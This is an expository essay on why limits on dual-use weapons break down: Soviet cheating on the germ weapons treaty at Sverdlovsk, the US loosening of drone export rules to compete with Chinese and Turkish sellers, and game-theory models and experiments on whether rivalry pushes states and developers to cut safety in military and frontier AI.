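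This story was plausible because anthrax had long been present among livestock in the region. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American account. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their version in the United States. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, attributing all the deaths to contaminated meat, and Meselson called the explanation plausible. The same intelligence agencies had earlier accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge had turned out to be unsubstantiated. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) suggests that this probably added to doubts about the American account.

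Meselson's team got into the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with relatives and a list of the dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, *Science*, 1994).

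The researchers then worked out where people had been in the daytime during the first week of April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, including survivors, and could place 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five of these patients neither lived nor worked in the area but had attended classes for army reservists at a neighbouring base, starting on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

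The team used wind records from the city's airport to date the exposure. Between the reservists' first class and the first known illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on Monday 2 April, and it seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory that day, so the team concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 into the air.

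The Soviet government had thus given a nearly correct death toll but a false cause, while the émigré newspaper had identified the cause and greatly overstated the toll. Meselson and American intelligence analysts still disagreed about how much had escaped. This mattered legally because a small amount could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. Even though the accident had killed people in a large city, outsiders took thirteen years to establish what had happened, and could do so only after the Soviet government fell. The wind evidence did not show what the laboratory was for.

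### Exposure and denial

The best evidence of the programme's purpose came from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. When British and American inspectors toured four sites in 1991, they found that equipment had been scrubbed or removed.

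Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, became the leader of independent Russia. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were true, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause for the deaths. He promised to end the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it, but they stayed in their posts. That September Russia agreed to let Britain and the United States visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out talks on how the visits would work until the talks collapsed in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin the government went back to saying that the Soviet Union had only ever done defensive research. In 2016 Zilinskas reported that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders.

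### Detection and disclosure

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, offers a theory of why some dual-use technologies are much harder to limit than others. They point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so having both cannot be what makes agreement impossible. They propose two other measures to explain the difference.

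*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. When integration is high, inspections are dangerous for the inspected state, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. An inspector looking for armed drones at a drone factory could learn how the whole industry works and where to bomb it.

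Vaynman and Volpe then sorted 24 weapons technologies by these measures and compared the results with the record of arms control:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements, with various kinds of verification | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones: no agreements. Biotechnology since 1953: a treaty without verification |

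They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". States there need close inspections to catch cheats and cannot afford to allow them.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved between categories. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets looked different, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed once spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair them could also wreck them. Both cases involved the same rivals, although relations between them also changed over these years.

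Biological weapons fit the theory less well than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe give biological and chemical technology the same scores. In both, military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, and the technology is widely used in industry but little used by armies. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system, which the chemical industry accepted after negotiating protection for its trade secrets. The technology made biological laboratories hard to inspect, but the chemical treaty suggests that politics also played a large part in ruling out inspections.

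### The same measures applied to AI

Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI in every respect. Both kinds of model are files of numbers running on similar chips. They are also developed in much the same way, because a model that learns to find greenhouses in satellite images has learned most of what it needs to find artillery. Software installed in a weapon is easier to identify as military, but a decision-support system can run in an ordinary data centre. Converting a civilian model to military use can be very quick and may require only new data or new instructions, whereas a Soviet vaccine plant had to change what it produced.

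AI is also highly integrated, since companies, hospitals, ministries and armies use it for a huge range of tasks, and copying a trained model costs almost nothing. An inspector would probably need access to a system's inner workings to learn what it was for, and that access could expose other military systems or valuable commercial methods. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI will fall in the dead zone and that attempts to control its military uses by treaty will face insurmountable problems. Dasdan's working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is similarly pessimistic and contrasts AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where it claims coordination succeeded. The Soviet Union, however, continued its biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban.

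However, the forecast goes beyond the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude technologies that merely enhance other weapons, as much military AI does. Ease of checking also varies between AI systems: the chips proposed for data centres might make it easier to check the training of the largest models, but they would help little with a finished model that a soldier carries on a small computer.

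Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, so that they need to observe only what a rival does. The Geneva Protocol worked this way, and gas on a battlefield is easy to notice. But other states can respond only after the harm is done. AI adds a further problem, because a bombed building looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as the target. Limits on visible results, such as attacks on hospitals, would be easier to check than limits on how much an officer relies on software.

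### How much the form of government explains

On the face of it, the case strongly supports the expectation that non-democratic states keep fewer limits. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same ban, and as far as anyone has shown, the democracy kept it while the dictatorship broke it on an enormous scale. Soviet secrecy helped the violation last, because no newspaper in Sverdlovsk could question the official story about meat and no court could demand the hospital records. After Gorbachev loosened censorship, Russian journalists began to publish local doctors' doubts in 1990, and Yeltsin ordered an inquiry the following year. But elections alone were not enough, since the military still defied Yeltsin after he had won one.

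American compliance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had renounced biological weapons before the treaty and did not much want them. The Soviet General Staff had more reason to cheat, because it thought the Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear strength and worried about a war with China.

Soviet officials also suspected the Americans of cheating, a suspicion the United States had encouraged. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret weapons programme continued, until other officials found out and stopped them in 1971. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily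 News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. There is no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained, but these date only from 1986 onwards.

The suspicion that the American programme continued was at least a convenient excuse for the Soviet one. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended, while the KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that it continued. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Regular inspections might have removed the excuse and made the Soviet violation harder to hide.

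Democracies share the blame for the lack of inspections. The United States agreed to drop verification in 1971, and in 2001 it rejected a draft inspection agreement that other states had spent years negotiating. The Bush administration argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets, which is almost exactly the dilemma Vaynman and Volpe describe.

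A government could hide a violation without Soviet levels of control, as South Africa did. It had joined the treaty by 1975, and in 1981 its armed forces began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme that used front companies posing as private laboratories. Apartheid South Africa was not a democracy, since it denied most of its people the vote, but white voters could change the government, and courts and newspapers had some independence. The programme still stayed largely hidden until the 1990s, and the full public hearings came only in 1998, four years after apartheid ended.

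## Armed drone exports: a voluntary limit undercut by a rival seller

The United States openly loosened its voluntary limit on selling large armed drones and explained why, whereas the Soviet Union hid its breach of the germ weapons treaty for nearly two decades. For years the United States had turned away most foreign buyers while China sold armed drones to some of the same governments. American officials reinterpreted the rule in 2020 and again in 2025, and both times they complained about foreign competitors. This is close to a textbook case of a rival weakening a voluntary limit, although the governments that wrote the limit had nuclear missiles in mind.

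### A missile rule that caught drones

The limit comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States, Canada, Japan and four West European governments announced in 1987. Its members, now 35, follow common guidelines when deciding whether to let their companies export missiles, drones or parts for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the most sensitive items, Category I, include any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" such exports whatever their purpose, and allow them only on "rare occasions". Members have more freedom to export Category II items, which include drones that can fly as far with a lighter load.

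Nobody can force an MTCR member to refuse a sale. The guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. According to a handbook from the MTCR (2017), the group takes no licensing decisions and changes its rules only by consensus. Members write the guidelines into their own export laws, which bind companies, but a government that wants to sell can reinterpret or amend its regulations.

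The rule covered drones because of how people used and thought of them in 1987. Most either flew one way, as targets for testing missiles, or watched a small area nearby. According to EU Non-Proliferation e-Learning, a teaching site, people then expected drones to become another way to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The regime exempts crewed aircraft. The American Reaper has more in common with those aircraft than with a missile, since it stays in the air for many hours, fires missiles and flies home, but it can carry enough weight far enough to count as Category I.

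### Buyers whom Washington turned away

From 2011 to 2019 the United States exported armed drones only to France. It refused requests from Jordan, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and all four bought Chinese drones instead (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*). Nigeria, Pakistan and Egypt had also begun operating armed Chinese drones since 2013, according to *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The Chinese drones were cheaper and less powerful than American ones.

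China is not a member of the regime, but in 1992 it promised to follow the guidelines, a promise no one could enforce. It says its export models fall just below the Category I threshold, which would mean Chinese companies designed them to stay within the letter of the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that press reports and outside experts name China as an exporter of Category I drones, which would mean China broke its promise.

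The United States and China also set different terms for buyers. A 2015 American policy required buyers to follow international law and promise not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, called it an advantage that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies".

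### Reading the rule differently

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. It circulated a paper in 2017, then proposed in March 2018 that drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour be moved into Category II. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, describes the attempt in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). American diplomats argued for the change at five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings of the regime, and revised the proposal several times, but a few members would not agree.

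On 24 July 2020 the United States went ahead alone and reinterpreted the regime's rules. A White House statement said that the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime, hurt American industry and left allies with inferior technology. The change covered the Predator, the Reaper and the unarmed Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration kept the change.

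Ford argued that this was no departure from the guidelines because evidence can overcome a presumption, as it can the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. But a court weighs the evidence against one defendant, whereas the new policy overcame the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft, using a speed test that the regime had declined to adopt. Officials would still examine each sale, as Ford pointed out, but without presuming denial.

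On 15 September 2025, the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an American official who said the aim was to become "the premier drone provider" and stop leaving the market to Turkish and Chinese companies. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, Reuters) reported that the change cleared the way for selling more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, one of the four governments that Washington had earlier refused.

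Two further rules in 2026 eased exports of smaller drones but did not change the 500-kilogram threshold. In January the Commerce Department let companies send certain civil drones to many allied countries without a licence, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* reports that the August rule lifted national-security controls from most drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometres. The previous flight-time limit was 30 minutes. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) says the aim was to make American manufacturers more competitive. In the same week the government put tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones.

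Competition looks like a cause of the loosening, since China was selling armed drones for years before the United States proposed any change. Loosening the limit did little for American sales at first. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Chinese sales had peaked in 2014, and Turkey overtook China. The center blames American adherence to the regime for the rise of both competitors. But Turkey is also a member, and its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the presumption of denial does not apply to it.

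### Who obtained armed drones

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, traced which countries pursued and which obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They tested whether a country's form of government, its desire for status, or security threats such as terrorism made it more likely to do either.

From 1994 to 2010, a state's form of government had no significant effect on whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both. The three researchers' article on China put the difference in obtaining armed drones at more than eight to one. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue them.

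The counts behind these results are small. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of those bought from China, and nine of the 11 were non-democratic when they first did so. With only 18 new owners, a few different decisions would have changed the ratio substantially. With only three owners, the finding for the earlier period is weak evidence of who would have bought armed drones in an open market. The evidence on who pursued them is more useful because it can include governments that tried to get them and failed.

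Horowitz and colleagues favour the explanation that non-democracies wanted armed drones no more than anyone else but could not buy them until China offered them without conditions. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that non-democracies want armed drones more, for instance because their rulers distrust pilots. If that were so, they should also have pursued armed drones more often before 2011, and the study found no significant sign of that. The supply explanation also fits the four governments that asked Washington first, and the finding in *China's Drone Diplomacy* that armies turned to Chinese equipment because they lacked other suppliers such as the United States.

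Supply cannot fully explain this pattern, though. The United States was selling armed drones to hardly any democracies either, and nothing in China's approach excluded them, yet only two of China's 11 customers were democracies. Many democracies, especially US allies, may have been wary of Chinese weapons. Non-democracies may also have placed more value on buying without conditions, which is a difference in demand for those terms rather than for weapons in general. The Arab uprisings of 2011 also gave several rulers new reasons to want armed drones just as China began to offer them.

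China's entry into the market probably explains when non-democracies began to buy armed drones, and these states' preference for sales without conditions helps explain why they bought more than democracies did. Purchases since 2019 could test this. Turkey has sold armed drones widely, and Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that the Netherlands, Spain and Italy have US-supplied armed drones. If supply was the main obstacle, the gap between democracies and non-democracies should have shrunk.

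### Whether to sell

Supporters of looser rules argue that refusing a sale no longer stops anyone from getting armed drones. Ford argues that it hands the market to the least scrupulous sellers and leaves allies worse equipped than their enemies. Washington can also influence how buyers behave, because American drones need American spare parts and ammunition, which it can withhold from a customer that breaks its conditions. CNAS (2017) recommended selling armed drones to close partners that accepted principles for their proper use.

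Some evidence suggests that drones have benefits. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied 18 countries and found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. Part of their analysis controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. In experimental war games, military decision-makers have favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. President Trump reasoned similarly when he called off air strikes on Iran after it shot down a Global Hawk drone in June 2019.

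Loosening the rule may also have done little harm to its original purpose. The Congressional Research Service cites two RAND reports that played down the danger of states turning such drones into cruise missiles for weapons of mass destruction. The regime had restrained sales of armed drones almost by accident, and the dispute is largely about whether that restraint was worth keeping.

Opponents worry about precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise relaxing it for missiles with conventional warheads. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026) that a White House strategy of August 2026 leaves open further easing of limits on missile technology exports, so that close allies can contribute more to common defence. That is a step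 in the direction Van Diepen feared, though the strategy also calls for keeping necessary restrictions.

Withholding spare parts gives a seller influence only if it is willing to lose the customer. A government that loosened its export rules to win customers away from Turkey and China has less reason to accept that loss.

Drone strikes have spread far beyond the United States. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos write that American operations caused the vast majority of deaths from drone strikes from 2009 to 2018, but 16 percent by 2021. They argue that drones make conflicts longer, deadlier and harder to resolve. Their view is compatible with the finding on terrorism, which Schwartz helped to produce, because a government can suffer fewer terrorist attacks while a civil war drags on. In *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties*, Drone Wars UK counts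 15 countries that have used large armed drones for strikes inside their own borders. In *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, the Stockholm institute SIPRI judges that many types of missile and drone operation violate the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate harm.

This evidence shows that the spread of armed drones harms people, but not whether American conditions reduce that harm, because the figures do not compare buyers of American drones with buyers of Chinese or Turkish ones.

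### AI with more than one supplier

If supply was the main obstacle, one country's refusal to sell AI for military or police use will mostly change who provides it and on what terms. Chinese companies already export surveillance systems. A refusal by every capable supplier could still work, but most of the important sellers belonged to the MTCR, and one large seller outside the group was enough to undercut it.

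If demand matters more, even a joint refusal would mainly delay determined governments, because they would build their own systems or adapt civilian ones. Serbia and Pakistan, for example, said they intended to use drone purchases from China to start their own programmes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

An AI company that runs its model in the cloud can cut off a customer in minutes, which gives it more leverage than a drone seller gets from controlling spare parts. The publisher of an open-weight model has no leverage, and a government that downloads the model doesn't need to find a seller willing to overlook its conduct. The argument for selling in order to keep influence therefore applies to cloud services, and it weakens as free models approach the quality of paid ones. Iraq and Saudi Arabia settled for less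 powerful drones, and a ministry that wants to sort faces or intercepted messages may likewise settle for a model some months behind the best.

Rules for AI exports that rest on a technical threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, could become outdated, as the 500-kilogram rule did. Chinese companies sold drones that China classified as just under that limit, and Turkey took most of the market with drones well below it. Ford drew a lesson from this for rules on cyber operations, which American diplomats were trying to base on an operation's effects instead of the tool used. That approach would suit AI in some respects, but an exporter has to decide whether to sell before there are any effects to judge.

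## Models and experiments on whether competition makes people drop safety limits

American officials blamed foreign sellers when they loosened the rule on drone exports, but they may have wanted to loosen it anyway, and researchers can't tell from one case which reason mattered more. They can study rivalry on its own with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They write down what each side stands to gain or lose and work out what it would do if it cared only about its own result. Experiments test whether people behave that way. Most of this work is about races to build powerful AI, where the limit is the care a developer takes over safety and nobody can enforce it.

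### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two rival states each have a voluntary limit on military AI, and each must decide whether to keep it without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented values for each outcome, first for state A and then for state B.

| | B keeps its limit | B drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limit** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A drops its limit** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

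Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose whether to keep a safety limit. If B keeps its limit, A gets 5 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping it. If B drops its limit, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping its limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop their limits and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep the limits doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

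Now suppose a state that drops its limit alone gets 3 instead of 5. A still does better by dropping its limit if B drops its own, but if B keeps its limit, A now prefers to do the same. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither side gains by abandoning it alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are tempted to settle for a rabbit each. The payoff might fall from 5 to 3 because a hastily built system is likely to fail, because the rival would copy any advantage within months, or because other countries would punish the first to break the limit. Britain and Germany seem to have been in roughly this position over poison gas in the Second World War.

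In the stag hunt, too, it is stable for both states to abandon their limits, so the outcome depends on trust. With these numbers, a state should keep its limit only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If keeping the limit alone were worth −3 instead of 1, that threshold would rise to 83 percent.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its model assumes that the winner's AI either serves the winner or destroys both sides. If destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. As the post points out, the harm from losing the race does not affect these thresholds, but the more a side fears losing, the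 more it must trust its rival before it will show restraint.

Researchers who disagree about which game describes an AI race between countries mostly disagree about the size of the costs and benefits. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk a great-power war and loss of control over the AI. It concludes that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each speed up development by spending less on reducing risk. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, though the countries may still race.

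All these arguments for restraint apply only if the danger falls on the state that drops the limit. When a government uses AI to track dissidents, or to choose targets with less care for civilians, most of the harm falls on other people. Nothing then reduces the payoff from 5 to 3 unless someone outside the government penalizes it for dropping the limit.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

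Real developers can also be more or less careful, rather than only keeping or dropping a limit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose how careful to be.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, the more the outcome of the race depends on capability rather than on low safety levels.

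The teams also have a level of enmity between 0 and 1. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, where the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one knows that its rival can score at most 1.0, by taking no precautions. It can match that score with a safety level of 0.3, so it wins with a 70 percent risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win. The weaker team could catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing. It now values its rival's success half as much as its own,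 so a 60 percent chance of the rival succeeding is worth as much to it as a 30 percent chance of succeeding itself.

If enmity is again 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the model sets each team's safety level at half its capability, so the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.65 and a 35 percent risk of disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. Each then has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety would raise the risk of disaster by as much as it raised the team's chance of winning.

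These two teams are closely matched, which makes knowledge especially dangerous. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with the same maximum and enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, adding teams or giving them more information usually increases the danger, but not always. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. If skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability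 than only their own. It is always safest if teams know no one's capability, including their own.

This result concerns information about how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping a limit, so it does not necessarily count against inspections. A government could in principle show that it tests its systems properly without revealing how good they are. This is hard in practice because, as Vaynman and Volpe argued about drone factories, an inspector who checks one thing sees many others.

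Abraham and colleagues object that the model does not account for why the teams invest in the race. The model also assumes that one winner's AI decides everything, whereas armies field many systems over many years, and the losing side's unsafe weapons can kill people too. It also treats a disaster as no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed that last restriction. In their model, two states each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing gives a state a head start, but if that state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is an equal loss for both states, which can be greater than 1.

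Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability largely decide the race. The model's formulas then divide the possibilities by how bad a catastrophe would be:

- If it is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other does.
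- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each prefers to pause even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the benefits, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Greater uncertainty about who would win has a similar effect. But if one state's lead is twice the head start that racing provides, there is a range in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

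The model shows that a moratorium can be compatible with a state's interests, but not that governments see their interests this way. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do, and cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office. The model also treats each government as a single rational actor that decides once, though the researchers acknowledge that election cycles can lead a country to act against its long-term interest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

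### Racing against a stranger

Models assume rational players, so experiments are useful for checking how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one anonymous rival. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps.

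Two safe players earned 1 unit each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with a player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

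These rules created different games in different groups. Over a race of average length, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10 percent group, slightly more than if both had played safe, but only 27 each in the 60 percent group. There, a player who always chose unsafe could expect 49 units against one who always chose safe, less than the 59 from also playing safe. For players who stuck to one choice throughout, the game in the 60 percent group was a stag hunt.

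From the second round on, participants still chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who liked to gamble would be less careful. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then searched for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence because they can be coincidences.

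The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe move were about twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. But in the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

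The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead seemed, if anything, to choose unsafe more often.

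To explain the behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who tend to adopt whichever of four strategies earns most. Some players are always safe and some are always unsafe. The others copy their rival's last move, after starting with either a safe or an unsafe one. In the main simulation, players who were always unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. Copiers who started unsafe did best at 60 percent, and copiers who started safe did best at 90 percent. Always playing safe was never stable, because a copier who started unsafe could win by half a step at little risk. The simulation matched the real choices best with a lot of randomness added, so it explains only the broad pattern.

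Inferring much about governments from this experiment would be risky. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Only winners risked a setback, so at 90 percent risk it made sense to stay slightly behind and let a reckless rival win. A real disaster may hit the loser too. The players decided alone, with only a few pounds at stake and no laws, advisers or chance to negotiate. They also saw their rival's moves immediately, whereas outsiders needed thirteen years to establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk. A government that reacts to rumours of a breach might abandon its own limit even though its rival has kept to the agreement.

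### Whether military AI is an arms race

American politicians often speak of an AI race with China, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins". Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* tests this language against the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example. In 2020 the Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

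Spending has risen since. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. (This evidently counts less than the $5 billion estimate did.) That growth, about 31 percent a year, is well above Wallace's threshold, but the threshold applies to whole military budgets, and AI is still too small a part of the Pentagon's to cause abnormal growth in the total. Scharre later told Rodriguez that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and that the real competition was over which armed forces could learn to use the technology.

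Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that arms race dynamics are already observable in military AI. They point to smaller wars in which armies test AI and others learn from the results, and to knowledge shared among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They don't use spending to judge whether there is an arms race, so they and Scharre could both be right. Spending is also a poor measure of software that armies can largely buy or copy from civilian companies.

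Scharre thinks the competition can be dangerous even without an arms race. He prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. The competition for speed that may push people out of military decisions is one example. A similar competition between automated traders has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading until people catch up, but nobody has that power over warring states.

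He also worries that armies will skimp on testing. Competition may make this more common, but armies sometimes do it without pressure from a rival. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the Pentagon carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the incomplete testing.

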